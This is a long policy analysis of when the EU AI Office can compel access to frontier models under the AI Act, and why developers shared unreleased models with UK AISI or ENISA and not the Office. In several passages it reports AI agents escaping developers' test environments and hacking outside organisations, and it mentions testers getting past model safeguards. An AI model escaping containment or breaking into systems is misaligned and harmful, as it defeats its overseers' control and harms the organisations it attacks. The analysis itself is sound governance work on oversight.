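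If formal investigations open this winter, the AI Office will have moved about as fast as the Commission usually does. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first case against X within months of the duties taking effect in August 2023. According to Christoph, none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

The AI Office could have begun an evaluation of another developer's model without telling the public. Article 92 requires the Office to consult the AI Board but not to publish its demand, and a developer would have little reason to disclose one. Given the spokesperson's statement, a secret demand to OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's break-ins is unlikely, but the statement does not cover Google, Meta, xAI or Mistral.

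## Whether the law reaches a model before it is released

It is unclear whether the Commission's power to demand a model for testing applies before the model is released. The AI Act's exemption for research and testing seems to put unreleased models out of the Commission's reach, but some of the Act's duties begin while a developer is still training a model. The power took effect on 2 August 2026. The next day, Stan (2026) took a more definite view in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writing that the Commission could evaluate models before their release.

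### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, exempts from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market. The July 2026 amendments did not change this wording. The developer must still follow other EU law, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which seems to mean planned trials outside the laboratory.

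The exemption covers companies as well as universities. Recital 25, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends it to "product-oriented" research, which describes most of what a frontier developer does before a launch. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers about the Act, also lists research, development and prototyping before release as exempt.

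Other parts of the Act support the developers' side. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, collects the arguments on whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, a closely related question. He points out that the Act treats AI systems, such as a chatbot with all its software, differently from the models inside them. It applies to a system once the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but to a general-purpose model only once the developer places it on the market.

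The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they are placed on the market. This could be a serious obstacle for the AI Office. Article 92 lets it evaluate general-purpose models, and a developer could argue that its unfinished model is not one yet.

Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. This exemption continues to apply once the model is in use, so a developer might want to claim it for a model that does AI research inside the company. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow. He compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at a product. By that standard, a model trained to study how deception arises would qualify, but one that improves the company's training methods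 would not. The comparison is imperfect because some pure science is done on a huge scale, as at CERN. But a model that a company plans to sell would fail the "sole purpose" condition anyway.

In April 2025, four months before the developers' duties began, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) listed the Act's relevance during development as one of the main uncertainties for companies.

### Duties that begin during training

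At least one of the Act's duties can apply before a model is released. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of knowing that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should estimate a model's training compute before the main run starts and notify the Commission if the estimate is above 10^25 operations.

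In the notification, the developer gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the number, which may be off by up to 30%. The AI Office learns from this that a large model is coming and who is making it, but not what the model will be able to do.

The AI Office learns more if the developer argues that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, because the developer should then provide actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason. A company openly building one of the world's most capable models has little reason to make this argument, so the office will usually get just a number and a method.

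The Commission interprets the duty to assess and reduce risks more broadly. In its guidelines, it treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the main pre-training run and expects developers to assess systemic risks continuously from then on. It also warns companies outside the Code of Practice that they may face more "requests for access to conduct model evaluations throughout the entire model lifecycle". Under the Commission's definition of the lifecycle, this amounts to claiming a right to test a model during training.

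A court may reject that claim. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind developers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The idea of an "entire lifecycle" comes from recitals 114 and 115, although Article 55 itself mentions risks that arise from a model's development.

These provisions can be reconciled if the duties cover development but the Commission can enforce them only after the developer places the model on the market. A company that skipped its risk assessment during training would then be in breach once it released the model, and the AI Office could ask what it had done months earlier. The early notification would be a deliberate exception. This seems the most plausible reading, because it gives both the exemption and the lifecycle duties an effect. But it would do little for pre-deployment access, because the AI Office could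 not test a model itself before release, only punish the developer's poor testing afterwards.

The Commission may have a better argument based on its definition of a model. Under the guidelines, everything a developer builds on the same pre-training run is one model, whether the developer builds it before or after release. If the developer has already put one version on the EU market, an unreleased new version is arguably not a pre-market model, and the exemption would not cover it.

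GPT-5.5 was already public when OpenAI gave its cybersecurity version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the first partners. If the Commission's powers had existed then, it could have argued for access to that version before any partner had it. The argument would fail for a model from a new pre-training run, the kind most likely to bring surprises. Outsiders often cannot tell which releases share a run, but the Commission could ask the developer.

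### Whether a restricted release counts

Mythos Preview raised a different problem, because Anthropic released it but not to the public. The Act defines "placing on the market" as the first time a developer makes a model available on the EU market. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The definition does not require a public launch. The Commission's examples include API access and a copy on a customer's own computers, so supplying a single business customer in the EU could count as placing a model on the market.

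Laura Caroli's explanation in April, that the Act left the EU on the sidelines because Mythos Preview was not on the open market, therefore needs a qualification. If any partner could use the model in the EU, Anthropic had probably placed it on the EU market, and its duties as a developer applied. Partners such as Apple and Microsoft have large European operations, but nobody has disclosed whether their European staff had access.

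A developer can avoid responsibility for a model under the AI Act by excluding its use in the EU. Under the guidelines, if a company outside the EU builds another developer's model into a product and sells that product in Europe, the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it has excluded use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". Anthropic's announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations comes close to such an exclusion. This rule gives developers an awkward incentive to offer Europe less, because doing so weakens the AI Office's claim to see the model.

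The exclusion may not have kept Mythos 5.1 off the EU market, though. On the same day, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the same model with extra safeguards, to the public. If the Commission is right that all versions of a model are one model, selling Fable 5.1 in the EU would also place the model behind Mythos 5.1 on the market there. The same goes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The AI Office would then have had good grounds since August to demand the less restricted versions, regardless of which partners Anthropic had listed. There is no public sign that the Commission has tried this argument. It would be harder to make for Mythos Preview, which had no public counterpart.

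### Whether internal use counts

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview six weeks before the first partners officially received it. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use that is essential for a product or service as placing the model on the market. A developer that relied on an unreleased model to run its customer service would probably meet that test, but one whose researchers were only studying the model would not.

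Pistillo goes further, arguing that the Act would apply from the first internal deployment and that Article 2(8) would exempt only the work before it. When companies use a model internally, they usually connect it to tools, data and permissions, which turns it into an AI system. Under the Act, a developer that supplies a system "for own use in the Union" puts that system into service. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the Act would have applied to Mythos Preview from 24 February instead of 7 April.

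A practical weakness of the argument is that the use must take place in the EU. Pistillo admits that it is unclear how courts will interpret this condition, and an American company could perhaps escape the Act by denying its European staff access to the model. The argument also relies on a recital to bring models into the Act earlier than the article on its scope suggests. The same recital exempts purely internal processes, an exemption that would cover little if nearly all internal use counted.

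Under the narrow reading, however, the Act might cover a modest AI system that a company uses internally but not the most capable general-purpose models, which, as Pistillo notes, could do much more damage. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids this problem by explicitly requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The EU Act contains no such explicit requirement, and Pistillo himself calls the question open.

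### What developers report under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice gives the AI Office some insight into models before and around their release, but that insight comes from documents. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), each company developing a model with systemic risk needs a safety framework that explains how it will identify, assess and reduce serious risks, with thresholds set in advance. It must then assess the model at planned points during development and decide whether to continue, add safeguards or stop. Under one measure that Pistillo quotes, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the remaining risks acceptable. The developer makes that judgement without needing the AI Office's approval.

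The framework covers the company's general approach, so the AI Office can learn about that approach before a particular model exists. The Model Report covers a single model, and Soder and Prović write that the developer submits it when releasing the model or shortly afterwards. This permitted delay means customers may be using a model before the AI Office has read its full safety case.

The report's contents are more useful than its timing. According to Pistillo, it must cover how the developer has used and expects to use the model, including to build or test other models. It must also explain how risks and safeguards differ between versions, and how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months. A report on one release could give the AI Office an early idea of what the developer plans next.

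The Code requires outside evaluation only in certain circumstances. The Commission has said it will take into account that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may not work consistently. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, also says that qualified evaluators are scarce. He wants every Model Report to state which version the evaluators tested, how they tried to draw out its abilities and what access they had. These details would help a lot. The snapshots of GPT-5.5 that UK AISI and CAISI received did not all behave alike, so a report that said only that outsiders had tested "the model" would leave it unclear which version they had tested.

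Even a very good report is no substitute for access, because the AI Office cannot use a document to run tests of its own.

The Code is also voluntary. OpenAI and Mistral had signed it when Soder and Prović wrote in July 2025, and Anthropic is also a signatory. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show that they comply in another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The Commission expects to understand these companies less well and therefore to send them more demands, including for access. Meta's refusal may therefore have made it more likely than OpenAI or Anthropic to face an Article 92 evaluation.

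### From training to release: an invented example

Suppose an American developer that has signed the Code plans a model called Alder for 2027, based on a new pre-training run. The table assumes the more cautious reading of the law, under which the Commission's powers begin when the developer places the model on the EU market.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What UK AISI or CAISI could have by agreement | What the AI Office could have by right |
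|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer estimates that training will take 4.0 × 10^26 operations | A briefing, if the developer offers one | A notification by 25 January, with the estimate and the method |
| 1 February | Pre-training starts | Little to test yet | The company's general safety framework, under the Code |
| 3 May | Staff start using an early snapshot | The snapshot, perhaps with reduced safeguards | Nothing more |
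| 7 June | American agencies get 30 days' access before the first partners | CAISI might take part, while UK AISI might have to wait | Nothing more |
| 7 July | Restricted release to American partners, with the EU excluded | A near-final version and its safeguards | Nothing more |
| 1 September | General release, including in the EU | Further tests of the released model | The Model Report now or shortly afterwards, and the power to demand documents and access |

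The AI Office hears about Alder first, since the developer has no duty to tell the British or American institute that it is planning a model. But the office waits just over seven months after the notification before it clearly has the right to use Alder. Its first tests would come later, because it must consult the AI Board and give the developer a deadline. By then, the two institutes could have been testing snapshots since May.

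Small changes to the example move the start date considerably. If one of the July partners were a German bank, the AI Office's right would begin on 7 July, eight weeks earlier, though still on the day of the first release. If Pistillo is right and employees in an EU office used the May snapshot, it would begin on 3 May. If the courts accepted the Commission's broadest claim about the lifecycle, the AI Office could demand access from 1 February. Depending on how the legal dispute is resolved, access in this example could begin up to seven months earlier. The dispute would matter less if Alder were a new version of a model already on sale in Europe, because the exemption might not apply.

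The British and American institutes get access before release only if the developer grants it, and Anthropic gave UK AISI none before launching Mythos 5.1. The AI Office's rights begin later, but the developer cannot withdraw them while it sells the model in the EU.

### The first test of the exemption

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments and hacked other organisations. The incidents gave the Commission a reason to ask about work that Article 2(8) seems to protect. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over them.

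Virkkunen confirmed that day that the AI Office had sent requests for information, but named no companies. Five days earlier, she had told the scientific panel that the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore probably not the only recipients. The questions covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot escape), external evaluation, and monitoring of how people use models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but according to Euronews, the AI Office judged these insufficient.

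The obvious objection to applying the Act is that the agents were still in testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes, and said that lawmakers had not foreseen this kind of problem. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells the Euronews report, also quotes an unnamed Commission official's response: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in there affected customers in the EU.

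The comparison explains why a regulator should care about an escape, but it fits the text of the Act badly. A company whose agent breaks out has not supplied anything to anyone. The Act defines systemic risk partly by effects on the EU market, but such effects do not determine when a model falls within its scope. The exception for testing in real-world conditions might help the Commission, since an agent on the open internet is outside the laboratory, but a court would have to accept that the exception covers accidents as well as planned trials.

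Bloomberg's unnamed sources described a second argument, which seems stronger. Although the Act exempts research, Stanciuc reports that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would not need to claim that an escape is a kind of release. If a developer later put the same model on the EU market, or had already done so with an earlier version, the Commission could say the company had failed in its duty to assess that model's risks throughout its life. The argument would be much weaker for a model that never reached the EU market.

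Another difficulty is that OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began. In the guidelines, the Commission promised to enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 against developers that were "not fully compliant on that date". It would therefore be safer for the Commission to pursue poor risk assessment or weak containment that continued into August than the July break-in itself.

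The outcome could also affect what companies must tell the AI Office without being asked. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and the Commission thinks this includes serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. If the duty applies during testing, companies may have to report escapes that happen before a model is released. According to Euronews, members of the scientific panel worry that many incidents go unreported.

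Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations within weeks. If it does, and a company challenges the result, the Court of Justice could settle how far Article 2(8) protects work before release, though that would probably take years.

Even if the Commission won, pre-deployment access might change little. The official's argument applies only after a model has escaped, and the risk-assessment argument mainly lets the Commission judge past conduct. Neither would entitle the AI Office to access a model still contained in the developer's test environment, which is where UK AISI and CAISI usually examine models.

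## Whether fear of enforcement made developers hold back

Because the AI Office probably cannot demand a model before its release, it needs a developer's cooperation to see one early, just as UK AISI does. UK AISI has often had that cooperation. Nobody has confirmed that the AI Office ever has. One possible reason is "enforcement exposure", the risk that a regulator later uses what a developer has shown it to order changes or impose a fine. The argument runs as follows:

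- The AI Office can act on what it sees.
- A developer therefore risks more by showing the office a model early than by waiting.
- So developers share unreleased models with institutes that cannot punish them, and not with the AI Office.

The testing of GPT-5.5 suggests why a company's lawyers might find this convincing. UK AISI found a way around the model's safeguards, and OpenAI released it before the institute could verify the fixes. If the AI Office had found the same weakness when it had its enforcement powers, the Commission would have had its own dated record that OpenAI knew about the problem. The Commission must show intention or negligence to fine a developer, and the record would help it show either. It would not have had that record if OpenAI had kept the model from the office until launch.

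This gives developers a plausible motive, but it does not show that any of them acted on it.

### What people close to the decisions have said

In March 2026, four months before the AI Office's powers began, one of its officials said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger companies hesitated even over the summary of their training data that the AI Act already required.

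The official was in a good position to know how companies behaved, but the remark doesn't explain why. The companies may have feared enforcement, or they may have feared copyright holders, since the summary has to be public. They may also have delayed because the Commission could not yet fine them. In that case, more enforcement would have led to more sharing, which is the opposite of what the argument assumes.

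In March 2025, Oliver Ilott, then director of UK AISI, said developers submitted models to his institute because they wanted to hear about problems (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). Ilott dealt with these companies, so his view deserves some weight, although it also reflects well on his institute. It explains why developers go to UK AISI but not why they would avoid the EU AI Office, where a competent tester could also find problems for them.

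Anthropic's public remarks have been friendly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said earlier in 2026 that the company was keen to share Mythos with governments allied to the United States, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. In July, Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, told a European Parliament committee that Anthropic welcomed its cooperation with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA, White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. Neither remark suggests fear of the regulator, but a company would be unlikely to admit such fear to the politicians who passed the law.

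Journalists have attributed a different reason to Anthropic, the need for clearance from the US government. According to Quartz, CNBC reported that the company considered this clearance a precondition for giving any foreign government access to Mythos. That report is second-hand, but it bears more directly on an actual decision than any of the evidence for the enforcement argument.

Outside observers can only infer developers' motives. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested in May that Anthropic might want only the best testers while keeping the risk of leaks and "bureaucratic drag" low, The Parliament Magazine reported. He called the AI Office an "unknown quantity". Dealing with a regulator may well involve more bureaucracy, but wanting to avoid bureaucracy is different from fearing a fine. Thurnherr and colleagues list the AI Office's role as a regulator among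 the differences that it and UK AISI should keep in mind when working together, but they do not argue that this role put developers off.

Some research suggests that the threat of enforcement may instead have encouraged developers to share their models. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) see advantages in having no regulatory powers, mainly less bureaucracy and fewer political fights. But they also think that being part of a government probably helped the institutes get models, because companies that refused risked stronger enforcement later. In September 2025 MLex similarly described developers' sharing with the British and American institutes as part of an effort to avoid strict rules.

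If that is right, developers may volunteer less to the EU for reasons other than fear. Cooperation might still help to prevent a strict law in Britain and the United States, but the EU already has one.

### Weak points in the argument

The AI Office can act on what it sees, but could not yet do so formally in the spring of 2026. A careful lawyer would still have worried, because the Commission could use information it received in April once its powers began in August.

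Developers of general-purpose models can evidently expect questions from the AI Office whether or not they volunteer anything. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That was a Monday, which is more believable than the Saturday given by Forkast. In the autumn, after OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their escaped agents, the office sent formal requests for more. This might seem to justify developers' worry, but OpenAI had already made its incident public, and the office complained that it had received too little.

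A voluntary test might even carry less risk of enforcement for a developer than a compulsory one. The Commission can order measures against a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious concern, and an informal test probably does not count as an Article 92 evaluation. The Commission might have to repeat the work formally before ordering measures, although the informal results could help it decide to begin a formal evaluation.

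Showing a model early is not obviously riskier than waiting. Developers already give the AI Office a lot of material under the Code of Practice and in compliance talks. By 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commission had "received certain information" from the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. Anthropic therefore gave information to a future enforcer while the Mythos controversy was at its height.

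A supporter of the enforcement argument could reply that sharing documents is less risky for a company than giving access to a model, because the company knows what is in the documents it wrote, whereas a tester may discover something it did not know. This is a fair reply, but it narrows the argument to fear of what testers might find.

Waiting also has disadvantages for a developer that intends to sell a model in the EU. The developer will face the AI Office after launch anyway, when changes are more expensive and a withdrawal would hurt customers. Early cooperation may earn some lenience. The Commission has promised signatories of the Code more trust, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine, but it has not promised that voluntary access to a model would reduce the amount.

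A developer loses much less by waiting if it does not plan to sell the model widely in Europe. The risk of enforcement therefore better explains why a developer would withhold a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released only to approved partners, than why it would withhold one about to go on general sale.

Sharing models only with institutes that cannot punish developers does not reliably keep the institutes' findings from the AI Office. A weakness that UK AISI finds may still reach the AI Office through the developer's Model Report, although the developer gains valuable time to fix it first.

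The American case complicates the argument that fear of enforcement made developers hold back. CAISI cannot punish a developer, but the Commerce Department, to which it belongs, barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an unnamed official said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The department then required licences to export or transfer the models, with financial and civil penalties for failing to comply. By the end of the month Anthropic had promised American agencies earlier access to its most capable models, so in this case at least, enforcement was followed by more cooperation.

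### What happened in the actual cases

If fear of the AI Office explained who received which models, developers facing the same EU law should have behaved in roughly the same way. Bodies with no power to punish developers should have had little trouble getting models, wherever they were, so within the EU, ENISA should have had better access than the AI Office.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code and faced the same maximum fines, but on 11 May OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to the EU and reportedly named the AI Office among the recipients, while Anthropic offered nothing until the end of the month. This is weak evidence against the argument that fear of enforcement made developers hold back. GPT-5.5 had been on general sale since April, so OpenAI had less left to reveal, and it is unconfirmed that the AI Office received anything. The earlier OpenAI model that ENISA received, before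 GPT-6 Astra, was GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). OpenAI was willing to be seen offering a model to the regulator, but the confirmed deliveries went to ENISA, which does not enforce the Act's rules on these models.

Germany's BSI is clearer evidence against the idea that fear of enforcement made developers hold back. It does not enforce those rules either, yet in April it had only held talks with Anthropic about Mythos Preview. The BSI could have passed its findings to Brussels, but Anthropic could have forbidden that in the terms of access. So something other than fear of a fine was enough to keep the model from a European government agency, and may have kept it from the AI Office too.

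UK AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 also counts against fear of enforcement as a general explanation, because the institute cannot fine anyone. ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1 in September either. Neither case rules out that Anthropic would have been even more wary of the AI Office.

The best evidence that fear of enforcement made developers hold back is that Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra went to ENISA. The Commission had asked for access for the EU in general, and the invitation it got back was for ENISA. But the EU had its own reasons to prefer ENISA. Members of the European Parliament had requested access for the agency, and it was expected to run the arrangements for secure access, according to EU sources cited by Il Sole 24 Ore. It is unclear who chose ENISA, so it is hard to give this evidence much weight.

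The timing of ENISA's access to Mythos 5 supports neither side. The access came after 2 August, which could suggest that the AI Office's new powers encouraged Anthropic to cooperate, but Anthropic had made its offer two months earlier, and ENISA does not hold those powers. The Next Web notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. Anthropic also kept its offer open as August approached, when fear of enforcement might have led it to withdraw, but it may have felt safe enough dealing with ENISA.

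### Other explanations

The best-supported alternative to fear of enforcement, in Anthropic's case, is that it needed American approval. On 28 May Bloomberg, in a story reprinted by the Miami Herald, quoted an unnamed person as saying that any final decision on EU access to Mythos would probably need the US government's approval. According to Quartz, Bloomberg also reported that the US government had already stopped some of Anthropic's efforts to expand its partner programme. According to a story on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Anthropic told EU officials to seek American permission, and the White House objected to sharing Mythos with foreign governments in general, not the EU in particular. MEXC's site is a poor source, but its account is consistent with the better reports.

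The reasons American officials gave had nothing to do with the AI Act. In June the official who spoke to Axios said that Mythos had to stay locked down until the US government had strengthened its own national security systems. That reason would apply to a German agency as much as to a Brussels regulator.

This explanation has problems too. Anthropic offered ENISA access within a few days of the Bloomberg story, which said that EU and Trump administration officials had not set a date to meet. Either American approval came very quickly or the offer depended on getting it later. UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview by April, so any American objection to giving foreign governments access did not stop that test. Before 12 June, no published order required Anthropic to ask permission. If Anthropic had other reasons to keep the model from the EU, it could have used Washington's wishes as an excuse.

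After 12 June, the export controls were a real constraint. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Techzine reports that even after the controls ended, only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 at first. ENISA probably needed the US government at least not to object in order to get the model in September.

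Security concerns about giving the EU access probably explain some of the delay. Hurel and colleagues found that developers restrict outside access for security reasons, and they list risks including model theft, stolen login details and access that lasts longer than intended. A tester who uses a model through an API never holds the weights, so the more immediate danger is that someone steals the tester's login and gains access to a model willing to help with hacking. In June the EU still had to set up a secure way for ENISA to use Mythos.

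The EU had security worries of its own. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* reports that the two sides had yet to settle how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems while ENISA used the model. Any delay over this came at least partly from European caution, and not from Anthropic's fear of a fine. But security does not explain why OpenAI could make an offer before the Commission had chosen a recipient or described its precautions, or why UK AISI was excluded after it had already handled earlier Mythos models.

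Others blame the EU's limited ability to test models. The Decoder argued in April that Anthropic was willing to cooperate but that Europe had no counterpart at the same technical level. Some AI Office officials agreed that their office was understaffed, according to LaCasse, citing Politico. By contrast, UK AISI hired researchers from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, which helped it win companies' trust, according to the think tank CEPA. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards for its tests, which they would have little reason to do if they doubted its competence.

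Capacity is a good explanation for why developers take unfinished models to UK AISI, since a company with a week to spare before launch will choose the tester most likely to find something. It explains the later cases poorly. OpenAI was prepared to give its model to the EU even though the AI Office was short of testers, while UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 despite its skills. The AI Office's lack of access may also make further access harder to get, because it is hard to build a record of good testing without models to test. In June CEPS (2026), another think tank, called for the office to have its own staff and tools for evaluating models' hacking abilities.

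The Commission may also have failed to ask clearly. In May its spokesperson would not say whether it had requested Mythos, and Anthropic made its offer within days of an in-person visit by Commission officials. Both facts are consistent with this explanation, but CEPS writes that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning for a place in Anthropic's partner programme, and OpenAI made its offer on its own initiative. A clearer request might have brought an offer sooner, but it could not have removed Washington's objections.

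OpenAI's initiative probably had a commercial side. LaCasse describes competitors positioning themselves as alternatives while the EU waited for Mythos, and OpenAI's offer also covered businesses. With Anthropic facing criticism in Brussels, OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to look helpful. This motive explains little about Anthropic's conduct, but it weakens the best counterexample to the enforcement argument, because OpenAI may have been nervous about the AI Office and still thought the publicity worth the risk.

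The table compares each explanation with the same cases. "For" means that the explanation predicts what happened, "against" that it predicts something else, and "neither" that the case is little help in judging the explanation.

| Explanation | OpenAI made an offer in early May, Anthropic did not | The BSI lacked Mythos Preview | UK AISI lacked Mythos 5.1 | Confirmed access went to ENISA, not the AI Office | ENISA got Mythos 5 only after 2 August |
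|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of enforcement | Weakly against | Against | Against | Weakly for | Neither |
| US government approval | For | For | For | Neither | For |
| Security in EU hands | Neither | Neither | Against | For | For |
| Limited EU testing capacity | Against | Neither | Against | Neither | Neither |
| No clear EU request | Neither | Neither | Against | Neither | Neither |
| Commercial positioning | For | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

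The explanation based on American approval fits Anthropic's behaviour best, and it is the only one here that reporters have traced to the company itself. It also fits the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, because the reported objections concerned Anthropic's Mythos, not OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic may also have had less freedom than OpenAI to ignore the US government's wishes, because it was in a dispute with the government over military uses of its models.

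But American approval doesn't settle which EU body should get a model, and fear of enforcement could still affect that choice. The American objections may have hidden any such fear, because a developer doesn't have to decide whether it trusts the AI Office if the US government blocks all access. Fear of enforcement was probably not the main reason the EU lacked Mythos in the spring, but it may be one reason the confirmed access went to ENISA.

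### Evidence that would settle the question

Some of the answers are probably in the Commission's files. EU rules on access to documents let anyone living in the EU request them from the Commission and agencies such as ENISA. Officials can withhold material to protect public security, international relations, commercial interests or investigations, so a request would probably produce many blacked-out pages, but even a partial release could help.

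The most useful documents would be the notes from the Commission's four or five meetings with Anthropic before 11 May and from the San Francisco visit in late May. If Anthropic asked the Commission to promise not to use test results in enforcement, that would be strong evidence that it feared enforcement. If the notes were mostly about American clearance or secure premises, the enforcement argument would look much weaker. The notes should also show when the Commission first asked for the model and whether it asked on behalf of ENISA, the AI Office or both.

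If ENISA's terms of access to Mythos 5 barred the agency from passing its findings to the AI Office but let it share them with other public bodies, the restriction would be hard to explain except by fear of the regulator. A clause expressly allowing ENISA to inform the AI Office would be almost as strong evidence against such fear. General confidentiality terms would prove little, because developers also ask for them from testers who have no power to penalise them.

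Judging whether fear of enforcement made OpenAI hold back requires the letter that George Osborne sent to the Commission in May and the Commission's reply. If OpenAI offered the AI Office a model and the Commission sent it to ENISA instead, then the EU, rather than OpenAI, kept the model from the AI Office. If OpenAI narrowed its offer to ENISA as August approached, the timing would support the enforcement argument.

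Mistral, a French developer, could provide a clearer comparison than either American company. It does not depend on the White House's goodwill, and France has had its own institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, since early 2025. If Mistral gave unreleased models to INESIA but not to the AI Office, the need for American approval could not be the reason. The AI Office's limited testing capacity might still explain the difference, unless the office had shown by then that it could test a model as well as INESIA.

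## Whether a power to compel can replace voluntary access

The AI Act gives the Commission the power to test a model even if its developer would prefer not to share it, which UK AISI cannot do. But this power probably begins only when the developer places the model on the EU market, and UK AISI has done some of its most useful work before release. Compulsion can therefore replace voluntary access for models already on the EU market, but the AI Office still needs developers' consent to test unreleased ones.

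### How the two routes compare for a tester

Voluntary access allows earlier testing, because a cooperative developer can share a snapshot weeks before launch, while it can still change the model. But the testing often stops too soon. UK AISI's experts were still trying to extend their attack on Fable 5 when Anthropic released the model. The Commission would start later, but it would have no launch date to meet and could keep testing for as long as it could justify the access.

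In law, a power to compel allows deeper access than voluntary agreement. The Commission can demand weights, source code and anything else the developer's own staff can use, while UK AISI gets what it can negotiate. For Mythos 5, that included the model's full reasoning text, which is substantial access, but Anthropic has not said that it shared the weights. The Commission has yet to announce an evaluation of any model, and a developer might challenge a demand for weights in court. Private evaluators have a weaker claim than either body, because the Code of Practice asks developers to give them "appropriate access" but, as RUSI points out, does not define it.

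Testers get more technical help from developers when access is voluntary, probably by a wide margin. They need to know which snapshot to use, how to connect it to tools and why a run has failed. Even a voluntary test can depend on the developer's engineers, as when a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards. The institute also helps developers by suggesting fixes, according to an April answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission can forbid a developer to obstruct a test, but it can hardly order an engineer to mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A developer that fears a fine will also want its lawyers to review every answer before it goes to the testers.

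A power to compel makes access more certain, at least for models on the EU market. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that British MPs were worried that UK AISI could not get some of the models developers had promised at Bletchley Park. In 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold models back from the institute, then reportedly reversed the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, credits the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. If that is right, Britain may have to lobby again for the next model. The AI Office does not have to persuade anyone once a model is on sale in the EU, though a developer can avoid the obligation by keeping the model out of Europe.

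Voluntary access has so far done better on publication too, even though developers often have a say in what testers publish. UK AISI has released detailed results, including unflattering ones about Mythos 5. The Commission's experts must keep what they learn confidential, and a regulator preparing a case has good reasons to say little. This could change in the long run, because an institute that depends on invitations has a motive to be tactful, while the Commission does not need a developer's goodwill to get its next model. There is no sign, however, that UK AISI has softened a finding.

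Only the compulsory route includes a power to act on a bad result. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, asked about OpenAI's escaped agents on 11 September, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. UK AISI can warn the developer and the public, but the developer decides what to do, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they launched GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 with checks unfinished.

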